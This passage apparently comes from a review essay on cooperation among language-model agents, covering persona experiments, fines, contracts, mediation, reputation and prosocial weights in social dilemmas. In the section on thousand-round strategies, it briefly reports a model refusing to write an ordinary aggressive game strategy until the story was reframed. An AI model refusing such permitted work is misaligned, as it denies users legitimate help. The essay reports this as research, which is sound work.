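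The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium. The first number in each cell is for the green-favouring scenarios (205 runs) and the second for the harmful-favouring ones (60 runs).

| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | Personas, payoffs visible | No personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 0 | 99.5 / 0 | 97.6 / 0 | 93.2 / 0 |
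| Mistral 7B | 100 / 0 | 90.2 / 0 | 98.0 / 0 | 50.2 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 / 6.7 | 97.6 / 0 | 95.6 / 6.7 | 52.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.3 / 0 | 74.6 / 0 | 96.1 / 0 | 16.6 / 90.0 |

Agents with personas reached the equilibrium of a harmful-favouring scenario in 4 of 480 runs, even though half of those runs showed them the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. With no personas and visible payoffs, the Qwen models reached equilibrium in 65% and 90% of runs. In the green-favouring scenarios, Qwen 32B reached equilibrium in 16.6% of runs under the same condition, compared with 96.1% with no personas and hidden payoffs, and 74.6% with personas and visible payoffs.

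Mistral reached about half as many green equilibria in that condition and never reached a harmful one, so the table disrupted its play without making it follow the payoffs. Llama's equilibrium rates hardly changed.

### Did identity override incentives?

The equilibrium rate is a strict measure because all four agents must choose their best reply. If each agent independently does so 80% of the time, all four do so in only 41% of runs. One activist that always campaigns brings the rate to zero, even if the other three follow their payoffs exactly. A rate near zero therefore doesn't show that most agents ignored the payoff table.

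The paper's other counts suggest that the payoffs did matter to agents with personas. In the harmful-favouring scenarios with hidden payoffs, the researchers classed between 28% and 58% of persona runs as green, depending on the model. With the table visible, they classed none as green for any model, including Llama, and these groups ended up in neither of the two outcomes. Some agents seem to have changed course when they saw the payoffs while others kept to their roles, so "overrides" is too strong a word.

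An agent's choice can fit both its role and its payoffs, only its role, or neither. Under its persona, the industrialist prefers profitability and flexibility but fears scandals that could bring regulation. In one run with a visible payoff table, Qwen 7B's industrialist polluted and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14, a choice that fits both the table and the persona. In another run, with hidden payoffs, it chose clean production and appealed to "corporate responsibility", which is not in its persona. That agent was neither following its payoffs nor obeying its instructions. An activist that campaigns at a loss is doing what its persona describes. So when two agents in the same game act against their payoffs, one may be failing while the other is obeying its instructions.

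Manoranjan and Gaikwad also claim that personas shift which equilibrium the agents select, since over 99% of equilibria with personas were green. That figure mostly results from how they built the scenarios. In each scenario, only one of the two named outcomes is an equilibrium, and with personas almost all the equilibria came from the 41 green-favouring scenarios. The percentages also don't match the counts. Without personas and with visible payoffs, 54 of Qwen 32B's 88 equilibria came from harmful-favouring scenarios, which is 61%, but the text gives 88.6%. For Qwen 7B, the counts give 27%, but the text gives 39.6%, which is the figure for both Qwen models pooled. Another count records no all-harmful outcomes, even in the runs behind the 65% and 90% figures, so those equilibria may not have been the harmful outcome.

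The collapse in the green-favouring scenarios is harder to explain. If Qwen 32B followed its payoffs without a persona, it should have done well there too, because all-green is an equilibrium in each of those games. Perhaps many of these games resemble Stag Hunt, and the agents chose the safer action. Or the model may have had trouble with a 16-row table. Either way, "payoff-aligned" describes its behaviour only in the 12 harmful-favouring scenarios.

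### The comparison prompt and the persona wordings

Each agent without a persona received a prompt that identified it as a numbered player in a strategic game and instructed it to choose an action "based on the payoff information provided". Removing the persona therefore also added an instruction to attend to payoffs, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It is unclear whether the agents with personas had a similar instruction. According to the appendix, all prompts with a visible table included an order to identify a Nash equilibrium, but the printed template for persona agents doesn't contain one. If those agents did receive the order, the case for calling their behaviour a failure is much stronger.

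The prompt also used loaded language outside the personas. It described polluting as maximising profit "via lax pollution controls" and clean production as accepting lower short-term margins. A model trained to avoid endorsing harm might be less likely to choose polluting whatever its persona, which could help explain why Llama and Mistral never reached a harmful equilibrium.

The researchers also varied the persona text. They count seven wordings but describe six:

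- the default
- a fuller paraphrase of it
- a bare role label
- a stereotype, such as an uncompromising activist
- synonyms for the role names
- the default plus an order to maximise the numerical payoff and use the persona only for style

On average, a scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different kinds of outcome across the wordings, and some produced five. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute this to the wording and not to chance, citing the lack of a significant difference between the four models (p = 0.27). That result doesn't rule out chance. To do so, they would have to compare the spread across wordings with the spread across repeated runs of a single wording.

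The last wording could have helped show whether the agents were failing or obeying instructions, because an agent that follows its persona out of obedience should also obey an order to set it aside. The paper reports no separate result for that wording.

### When the persona states the values outright

Abels and colleagues tested the obedience reading more directly. They used 24 personas that described priorities in ordinary words, such as caring only about one's own earnings or caring equally about money and the environment. Three open models of about 30 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. The researchers then estimated the priority weights that best explained the models' choices, allowing for short-sightedness, habit and random error.

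The models largely did as instructed. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. Personas with an intended altruism share of 0 had an average estimated share of 0.05, and those with an intended share of 1 averaged 0.93. An agent that gives up its own earnings under a persona with an intended share of 1 is following its instructions.

However, the models did not always follow their assigned personas closely. A persona that cared only about the environment should have put a weight of 1 on it, but the estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about averting a collective loss and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. Personas meant to put a third and a half of their weight on money ended up with nearly the same weight, 0.47 and 0.48. A deployer can expect these models to distinguish a selfish persona from an altruistic one, but not to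 reproduce a particular balance between aims.

Without any persona, all three models played almost entirely for their own earnings, even though they had given both players' earnings about equal weight in separate one-off allocation tasks. Testing a model's values outside the game is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it plays.

### Dispositions over a thousand rounds

Most deployed agents deal with each other repeatedly, so an aggressive agent may face retaliation. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each prompt asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy. GPT-4o translated the strategies into code, and the researchers played them against each other. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 points a round, and mutual defection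 earned each 1.

The models mostly wrote strategies with the disposition they were asked for. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% of rounds against its cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies playing each other almost always cooperated. Neutral strategies behaved like cooperative ones. The full paper leaves open whether the models had trouble distinguishing neutral from cooperative or lean towards cooperation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), the shorter conference version, favours the second explanation for GPT-4o. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academics hiding findings from a colleague, but stopped refusing when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

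These are the average points per round for GPT-4o's strategies with the plainest prompt:

| Own disposition | Against a cooperative strategy | Against an aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 1.81 |

If every firm on the purchasing platform picks a disposition for its own agent, their choices form a Stag Hunt under these payoffs. Once the other firms' agents are aggressive, a firm does better with an aggressive agent too, and each firm's payoff stays at 1.81. This depends on the prompt, however, because when GPT-4o first criticised and revised its strategies, the cooperative ones earned more against every type of opponent.

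A follow-up with newer models is less encouraging about large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write "selfish" and "collective" strategies for three group games. They then simulated users who tended to copy the model and disposition of better-earning peers. In larger groups, the populations became mostly selfish and welfare fell. The payoffs partly explain this. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, an agent in a group of n loses 1 − 2/n units for each unit it contributes, which is 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The strategies also received only the number of agents that had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular defector.

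A persona can also matter less than the model that plays it. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas, from "forgiving" to "vengeful", on four small open models. Each played 15 rounds of a similar dilemma, in Portuguese, against GPT-4.1 mini. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Two models cooperated throughout most of their sessions, while the other two, both Gemma models, varied more.

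### Is choosing a persona a governance decision?

Manoranjan and Gaikwad argue that personas can change a group's outcome as much as incentives do, and that designers often assign them without realising it. Their argument holds for policy simulations despite the problems with their experiment. An analyst who ran the 12 harmful-favouring scenarios on Qwen 32B with visible payoffs would find that agents with personas never settle into the equilibrium, while numbered players do so in nine runs out of ten. The difference comes from the prompt, so it would be a mistake to present either result as a forecast of what industrialists will do. A prompt without a persona isn't neutral either, because "choose based on the payoffs" gives the agent the values of a payoff-maximiser.

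One objection is that almost any setting would count as a governance decision by this standard. Swapping Qwen 32B for Llama 8B reduces the 90% to zero, a change as large as any persona effect in the experiment. Manoranjan and Gaikwad largely accept this point. They want developers to document personas and payoffs and to evaluate several configurations, and they warn that different models can lead to different conclusions under identical set-ups. It is also doubtful that deployers decide the outcome by assigning a persona whose effect they can't predict. The results support testing personas more than they support relying on them to steer agents.

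The case is weaker for agents that place orders or move money. The main experiment used small, older models that made one decision each, in roles with strong associations. No study appears to have repeated the four-role design on frontier models. Related evidence on commercial models is mixed. Leon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sakai and others in which an agreeable personality led to cooperation in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Gemini and Claude cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one when the payoffs were fractions of a point.

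## Changing the incentives, and what incentives cannot reach

A persona is meant to change what an agent wants, while mechanism design changes only the agent's situation, so that an agent pursuing its own payoff has reason to choose what the designer wants. The designer starts from the desired outcome and works backwards to the rules. On the purchasing platform, the simplest such rule is a fine for stockpiling, which the platform deducts from the agent's budget.

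### How large the fine has to be

Suppose the platform charges f points for every stockpiling order in the purchasing game. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2 | −10 |
| **Defect** | −f | −6 − f |

Without the fine, defecting leaves a player 2 points better off than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 4 points better off if the other player defects. A fine above 4 points therefore makes cooperation dominant, while a fine below 2 leaves defection dominant.

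When the fine is between 2 and 4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With a fine of 3, an agent gains by cooperating only if it thinks the other will cooperate more than half the time. If each expects the other to defect, both stockpile and lose 9 points, which is worse than having no fine. The platform can avoid this extra loss by giving each agent's fine to the other. The thresholds stay at 2 and 4, but the fines cancel out if both defect.

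Imperfect detection raises the fine needed to make cooperation dominant. If the platform catches one stockpiling order in four, a defector pays f/4 on average, so the fine f must exceed 16. If the platform also fines one honest order in twenty by mistake, cooperators pay f/20 on average. Only the difference between the two, f/5, deters defection, so the fine must exceed 20.

The fine must also grow with the stakes. Multiplying every payoff in the original game by a positive number k raises the thresholds to 2k and 4k (or 16k for the upper one with one-in-four detection). A fixed fine of 5 makes cooperation dominant at k = 1, leaves two equilibria at k = 2, and no longer supports mutual cooperation at k = 3. A deployer who writes a fixed fine into the accounting software needs to revise it when the orders become more valuable.

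### Four mechanisms compared

These thresholds apply to an agent that minimises its expected losses. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how language models respond to four kinds of mechanism, in what they believe is the first such comparison. They used four social dilemmas:

- A prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1.
- A public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
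- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Slightly undercutting the other seller pays at every level above $2, so rational sellers end up at $2 each when they could have had $5.
- A trust game. An investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner whose business multiplies it by four. The partner decides at the same time whether to share the returns, and does better by keeping them.

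The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own total points. Without a mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game.

The mechanisms are easiest to follow on the purchasing platform.

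With **repetition**, the same agents meet again and see what the other did before. An agent that stockpiles this month saves 2 points. If the other agent then stockpiles every month from then on, the first loses 4 more points a month than it would have under cooperation. Cooperation can last if the chance of a further month is at least one third. This threshold is the same for every k because the gain and the punishment grow in proportion. In the experiment, the stated chance of another round was 80%, and agents saw the last three rounds.

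With **reputation**, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, which helps the agent tell whether the partner defected unprovoked or to punish a defector.

**Mediation** adds a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan everyone can read. The platform could promise to order modestly for both firms if both delegate, and to stockpile for a firm that delegates alone. Delegating then never does worse than ordering independently, and does at least 4 points better when the other agent delegates too.

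**Contracts** let agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do, like the fine paid to the other agent.

Only contracts change the payoffs of a single round, and only mediation adds an action to it. Repetition and reputation leave the round unchanged, but add later rounds and show the agents a history of past play. The two versions of reputation differ only in the information they give agents. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding talk, commitments announced by one player, and third-party recommendations, because defection stays dominant under each. Their software counted contract payments in the scores, whereas the contracts in GT-HarmBench existed only in the prompt.

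In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in these games, though the strongest version of this result requires the fuller records for reputation. The theorem behind the result also allows universal defection as an equilibrium, so it does not establish which mechanism will work best. The table shows average payoffs on a common scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 100 is what they earn if all cooperate.

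| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts rank first on average mainly because of the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game, and contracts and mediation were nearly tied in the prisoner's dilemma. Reputation failed almost completely in the traveller's dilemma. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, the reverse of how reputation is supposed to work.

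The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 on this scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 and GPT-4o 45. Scores can exceed 100 because payments move points between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, though the margin of error is wide. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. GPT-4o scored only 24 under mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

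They also simulated a population in which better-earning models gradually replace the others. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 2, while under repetition, mediation and contracts it rose to 99 or 100. This is good evidence that the mechanisms reward capable self-interested models for cooperating. However, the simulation reused the payoffs from the earlier games and no agent learned, so the rise comes from lower-earning models being replaced. A platform whose customers bring their own agents should expect results closer to those in the table.

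The agents wrote the contracts and mediators' plans themselves, then voted on the proposals. In the public goods game, 94% of contract proposals would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant (never worse than defecting, and sometimes better). In the trust game, most models achieved this in only 50% to 67% of cases. One good proposal was often enough, because agents tended to vote for it. A deployer could supply that proposal.

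Tewolde and colleagues suspect, though, that contracts are too complicated for weaker models to reason about. In a Stag Hunt where the best outcome pays 5, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B each averaged about 3.5 with contracts, but 4.4 and 4.9 respectively with repetition. They ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so the large gaps between mechanisms are more reliable than the result for any one combination.

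### Choosing what agents can see of one another

An operator may be unable to change payoffs but still control which records each agent sees. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, put 20 agents running Llama 3 70B in a random network. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours for 20 rounds. A separate governing agent, trained by reinforcement learning to raise the sum of all payoffs, decided what each player saw. It could show the last pair of actions, add both players' long-run cooperation rates, or add the rates of all the player's neighbours. (It could also withhold everything, an option the researchers restricted as unrealistic.)

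They first checked whether the records affected the model's choices. When the model saw only the last round, it cooperated in all 100 trials after mutual cooperation, in 49% after mutual defection, and never after one side had exploited the other. When it also saw long-run cooperation rates, and these were low for both it and its neighbourhood, it stopped cooperating even after a round of mutual cooperation. When both rates were high, it cooperated every time after mutual defection. It almost never cooperated with a partner that had just exploited it, whatever the long-run rates were.

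An operator could therefore repair a quarrel by showing an agent's good record and withholding a bad one. Chen and colleagues report that the governing agent produced more cooperation than fixed levels of disclosure did, and they value the method because it leaves agents free to choose without reducing their payoffs. They also call it an early implementation with limited scale, and it used a single model that is now old.

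The poor results for fuller reputation records in *CoopEval* also suggest that more transparency does not necessarily increase cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the method works among payoff-maximising agents only if they may meet again. An agent that discovers the operator is hiding unfavourable records also has good reason to discount the favourable ones, but the experiment did not include this possibility.

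### When a rule cannot tell two situations apart

So far the platform has known, at least some of the time, whether an order was stockpiling. Suppose instead that it sees only the size of the order. In most months a double order is stockpiling, but occasionally a firm's own sales surge and it needs twice as many sensors. A fine on double orders would punish that firm too, but if the platform exempted surges, every agent would have a reason to claim one.

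Economists call a contract incomplete if it fails to say what should happen in every circumstance that matters. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (a different group from the one behind *Emergent Risks*), apply this idea to AI agents. They conclude that some welfare losses lie beyond any realistic mechanism and that agents must therefore care about one another's welfare. Their argument has three premises:

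1. A rule can depend only on states of the world that it can tell apart. If it can't distinguish a surge month from a normal one, it must treat them alike.
2. Some indistinguishable states call for different actions. Modest orders are best in a normal month, and a double order is best for the firm with a surge.
3. Whatever the rule, there are some such states, with a positive probability of occurring, in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium among self-interested agents.

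It follows that self-interested agents fall short of the highest possible welfare on average, even if they always reach the best equilibrium available.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and a rule might fail to separate two states for many reasons. Huang and colleagues list facts that the parties know but can't prove, the cost of writing clauses for rare events, states too complex to describe, deliberate vagueness and the cost of enforcement. They also discuss an objection from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that indescribable states need not matter. Parties who can foresee their possible payoffs, and can commit not to renegotiate, may be able to write the contract in terms of payoffs instead. Other economists doubt that such commitments are realistic. The dispute is relevant to software agents because an operator can block renegotiation in code far more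 easily than a court can forbid it.

### Does the proof establish the conclusion?

The third premise is that in some states the best outcome isn't an equilibrium. The theorem's conclusion, that equilibrium play is worse than the best outcome, follows almost entirely from this premise in a few lines.

The first two premises also do not imply the third. A single rule can have several equilibria, including one that is best in normal months and another that is best in surge months. Huang and colleagues score a rule by its best equilibrium in each state, so such a rule would have no shortfall. The third premise also fails if the rule can observe everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They acknowledge both exceptions and reply that complete contracts are generally thought unrealistic. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how common the problem is,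 and the theorem does not prove it.

The paper's appendix supports the premise better, giving two conditions under which it must hold in a one-off dilemma where defection is dominant. The first is that some agent can defect from the best outcome without changing the evidence. Any fine or reward is then the same whether or not it defects, so it defects. The second is that some agent gains more by defecting from the best outcome than the largest difference the rule's payments can make to its payoff. That agent defects even when everyone can see it.

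Both conditions can arise on the purchasing platform. An agent gains 2 points by defecting from mutual cooperation. With one-in-four detection and a maximum fine of 7, the expected penalty is only 1.75, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Raising the maximum to 17 would make the expected penalty as high as 4.25, enough to deter defection even though the evidence is noisy. When an order leaves no evidence of stockpiling, no fine will help. Repeated interaction might still help, since the other agent may notice stockpiling that the platform can't prove and retaliate the next month.

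Huang and colleagues also claim that every mechanism loses at least some fixed positive amount. This is stronger than saying that each mechanism loses something, because with infinitely many mechanisms the losses might shrink towards zero. Their appendix justifies the claim if every mechanism fails in at least one state and the sets of states and actions are finite. Let γ be the smallest welfare loss, across all states, from choosing a combination of actions that isn't the best for that state, and let p be the probability of the least likely state. Each mechanism loses at least γ in a state where it fails, so its average loss is at least p × γ, which is positive because the sets are finite.

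The argument holds only if the third premise is true for every mechanism and agents don't randomise in equilibrium. An agent that chose the best action 99.9% of the time could bring the loss well below γ, and some finite games have no equilibrium without randomising. The guaranteed minimum loss may also be tiny. If surges occur in one month out of ten and the least harmful mistake loses 1 point, the minimum is 0.1 points a month.

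### Giving agents a stake in the total

The proposed remedy is to change the agents. Suppose each agent values its own payoff plus w times social welfare, where w is its prosocial weight. A self-interested agent has w = 0. In the original purchasing game, without a fine, an agent now values the outcomes like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −2 − 4w | −10 − 10w |
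| **Defect** | −10w | −6 − 12w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 6w exceeds 2, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when w is above 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 2w exceeds 4, so cooperation becomes dominant when w is above 2. When w is between 1/3 and 2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as they were with a fine between 2 and 4.

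The weight has two advantages over a fine. Its thresholds stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by k, and it works even when only the agent has the relevant information. An agent with a high enough weight orders double in a surge month and holds back in a normal one, even though the platform can't tell the months apart. But the agent needs to know roughly how much its order costs the other firm. In proving that a finite weight can be enough, Huang and colleagues therefore assume that agents have the information to identify the best outcome.

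They also used models' choices in ordinary two-action games to estimate the weight the models show without a prosocial prompt. The estimates were 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast, all below the 1/3 that the purchasing game requires. The estimate for GPT-4o was at least 4.1, though the data set almost no upper limit on it. The best fit for GPT-5.4 Mini would have been a negative weight, but the procedure didn't allow one.

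### Hidden effort

To test contracts against prosocial agents, Huang and colleagues built prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts in which each player had four actions, combining a choice to cooperate or defect with a choice of high or low effort. No contract could depend on effort. Agents running on five models had no contract, negotiated one that nobody enforced, or negotiated one that a coding model turned into a program. The program could fine players, move points between them or override an agent's choice to cooperate or defect. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some were told to maximise the group's total, and some were given neither instruction.

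These are the percentages of games that ended in the outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over the five models:

| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39 | 87 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15 | 28 | 100 |
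| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 17 | 94 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, enforced | 32 | 82 | 98 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts, which is about 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in Stag Hunt (the averages in their text differ slightly from those in their table). In the ordinary two-action games, where contracts could cover every action, the gap was 16 points and could be due to chance. This contrast fits the claim that hidden effort limits what contracts can do.

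The middle column weakens the claim considerably. Agents with neither instruction reached the best outcome in 82% to 94% of games once they had a contract, enforced or not. A deployer would get most of the benefit by giving ordinary agents an agreement, without making them prosocial. It isn't clear why an unenforced agreement helped so much. One printed prompt tells the agent to honour its commitment, so some of the agents may have been following that instruction.

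The prosocial scores were nearly perfect, but these agents were shown the payoffs and told to maximise the total, so they only had to find the largest sum and choose their part of it. This is the limiting case of a very large w, and it tests instruction-following more than whether a moderate concern for others would be enough.

The size of the gap also says little about how much welfare hidden effort must cost. Take a game in which, before effort counts, mutual cooperation pays each player 12 and mutual defection 0. If a contract forces both to cooperate, the paper's formulas leave them with this choice:

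| | B makes high effort | B makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A makes low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

This is a game of Chicken over who does the work. If neither agent randomises, one shirks in equilibrium, and the total is 19 instead of 20. Mutual defection with high effort would have given −4, so the contract recovers 23 of the 24 points between mutual defection and the best outcome. A total of 19 still counts as a failure in the percentages above.

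Actual losses were larger than this minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, and in Stag Hunt they earned 87%. Some contracts failed to secure cooperation (82% of choices in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative). Both agents could also shirk at once, which gives a total of only 12 in the example.

### The shared fishery

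The second experiment adapted GovSim, the common-resource benchmark from the first section. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, for up to 12 months. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully each month and the group catches 600 tons in a year. In a second version, the growth factor was either 1.5 or 2.5, chosen at random. The researchers varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five and ran 900 simulations.

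Averaged over all contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake alive 4.2 months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tons. With enforced contracts, the catch was 28 tons lower than without a contract when growth was steady, and about the same when growth varied.

With steady growth, though, hidden information can't explain why the contracts fell short. A rule of 10 tons per agent requires no information that the program lacked, and at full stock it is the best sustainable rule. The agents often wrote a more cautious rule and kept it, revising an inefficient contract in only 12% of the rounds where one was in force. When the lake held 70 tons, one group running on Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on 6 tons each for the coming month and planned to move up to 10 as the lake recovered. The coding model turned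 this into a program that assigned everyone 6 tons every month until the group replaced it. This result is a reason for deployers to check and update their contracts, but it isn't evidence that contracts are bound to fall short.

Enforcement held catches to the agreed limits, but selfish agents still tried to exceed them in 28% of rounds, compared with 39% when nobody enforced the contract. If an operator removed the limit after a period without overfishing, some overfishing would probably return.

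### Who exploits the prosocial agent?

A self-interested agent can exploit a prosocial one. If an agent with a weight of w = 3 meets a self-interested agent on the purchasing platform, the first orders modestly and loses 10 points, while the second stockpiles and loses nothing. With a weight between 1/3 and 2, the first agent would stockpile against an opponent it knew to be selfish, and each would lose 6. A moderate weight therefore gives some protection, but only if the agent can recognise a selfish opponent.

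Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent could cause a collapse in their fishery, and that a lone exploiter did better than the others. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code or prompts for a prosocial instruction before agreeing to work together. This is plausible when one operator runs every agent, but competing firms may be unwilling to reveal their prompts. Including the instruction also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it.

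The weight does nothing for outsiders either, since two sellers who care deeply about each other's profits would also count as prosocial.

Prosocial weights can also lower the fine needed to make cooperation dominant. Suppose a stockpiling agent has to pay its fine to the other agent. If both agents have w = 1/2, a payment above 3 is enough, whereas purely self-interested agents would need a payment above 4. However, the operator can't confidently infer an agent's weight from its order history, so it would have to set the payment for the least prosocial agent it expects to admit.

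## Separating what a rule does from what it says

When agents order less after the purchasing platform introduces a fine, they may be responding to the deduction itself or to the sentence describing it. The same uncertainty applies to any deployment rule written in the prompt, including one about which agent loses budget after a joint failure.

To find out whether a rule works through its wording or its consequences, an experimenter can rewrite or delete the sentence without touching the software, or change the consequence and keep the wording. Many comparisons change both. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement in simulated markets, while a regime of enforced sanctions did. But that regime also published its rules to the agents, so what they read changed along with the consequences.

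Deleting a sentence is a problem when it contains a fact that a careful agent would use, because the deletion removes knowledge as well as wording.

### Duties and penalties in human experiments

Economists who study law have the same problem, because a statute both states a duty and attaches a penalty. In *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) kept the marginal incentives fixed and varied the minimum contribution that a rule demanded. Different minimums led to significantly different average contributions. But contributions still declined, and unexpectedly increasing the minimum raised them only temporarily. In later experiments, reported in *How laws affect behavior*, Galbiati and Vertova (2014) found that stated minimums strongly sustained cooperation once some incentive backed them, even a non-binding one.

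The effect of announcing a rule also depends on the game. Bohnet and Cooter (2003), in *Expressive Law*, imposed a probabilistic penalty on one of the choices. Announcing the penalty had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game, play jumped to the better equilibrium. McAdams and Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, held sanctions and legitimacy constant and found that a mandatory rule influenced compliance only when the parties had a reason to coordinate. What a rule says seems to matter most when players need to guess what the others will do.

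### A game about who bears the loss

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, studied language models in a game of this kind. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the experiment on adaptive disclosure.) The rules under test are consequence-allocation rules, which settle who bears the loss when a group falls short of its objective. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to pay a target sum into a common fund. Payments stay in the fund. Once it reaches the target, the game ends and every remaining agent survives. If a round ends short, one of five rules applies:

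- **All-or-nothing:** nothing happens before the last round.
- **Random:** the rule eliminates one agent by lot.
- **Vote:** the agents vote one of their number out.
- **Poorest-out:** the rule eliminates the agent with the fewest units left.
- **Richest-out:** the rule eliminates the agent with the most units left.

An eliminated agent forfeits its unspent units. Under every rule, a shortfall after the third round eliminates all remaining agents. Elimination represents operational losses such as throttling or shutdown. The standard prompt gave each agent the goal of surviving and becoming the richest.

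There are 19 ways to divide 12 units among three agents in whole numbers. Chen combined each division with each target from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. Seven models played every context under every rule four to six times, for a total of 33,924 games. Only the rule and the clause stating it changed between conditions. The main results therefore measure the combined effect of a rule's wording and its consequences.

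### Resources of 1, 5 and 6

Suppose the agents A, B and C have 1, 5 and 6 units, and the target is 10. B and C have 11 units between them, so they could meet the target without A. If the poorest-out rule applies and everyone contributes at once, with A giving 1, B giving 4 and C giving 5, all three survive. A has nothing left, and B and C have 1 unit each.

If C gives 4 instead, the fund stops at 9, the round fails, and the rule eliminates A. The survivors need one more unit. B has 1 and C has 2, so B will be eliminated next if the second round also fails. That gives B good reason to pay the missing unit, and if it does, C finishes with 2 units instead of 1. If B refuses, the rule eliminates B, and C pays the unit itself in the last round. C then finishes with 1, the same as if it had paid in full at the start, so it loses nothing by letting A be eliminated and may gain a unit.

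B has another reason to hold back, because a large payment in a round that fails can make the payer the poorest. If B gives all 5 units while the others give nothing, B has none left and is eliminated instead of A. As long as B and C each keep more than 1 unit, only A is in danger. If B and C each expect the others to pay nothing, neither has a reason to pay yet, and A's single unit cannot change that. Chen describes this opening, in which nobody pays, as stable play. It doesn't help B and C as a pair, because they must now pay all 10 units themselves, when A would have paid one of them.

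An empty first round leads to quite different positions under the other rules:

| Rule | Who goes out | Units left | Can the survivors still reach 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody | 12 | Yes |
| Random | Any of the three | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A went |
| Vote | Whoever gets most votes | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A went |
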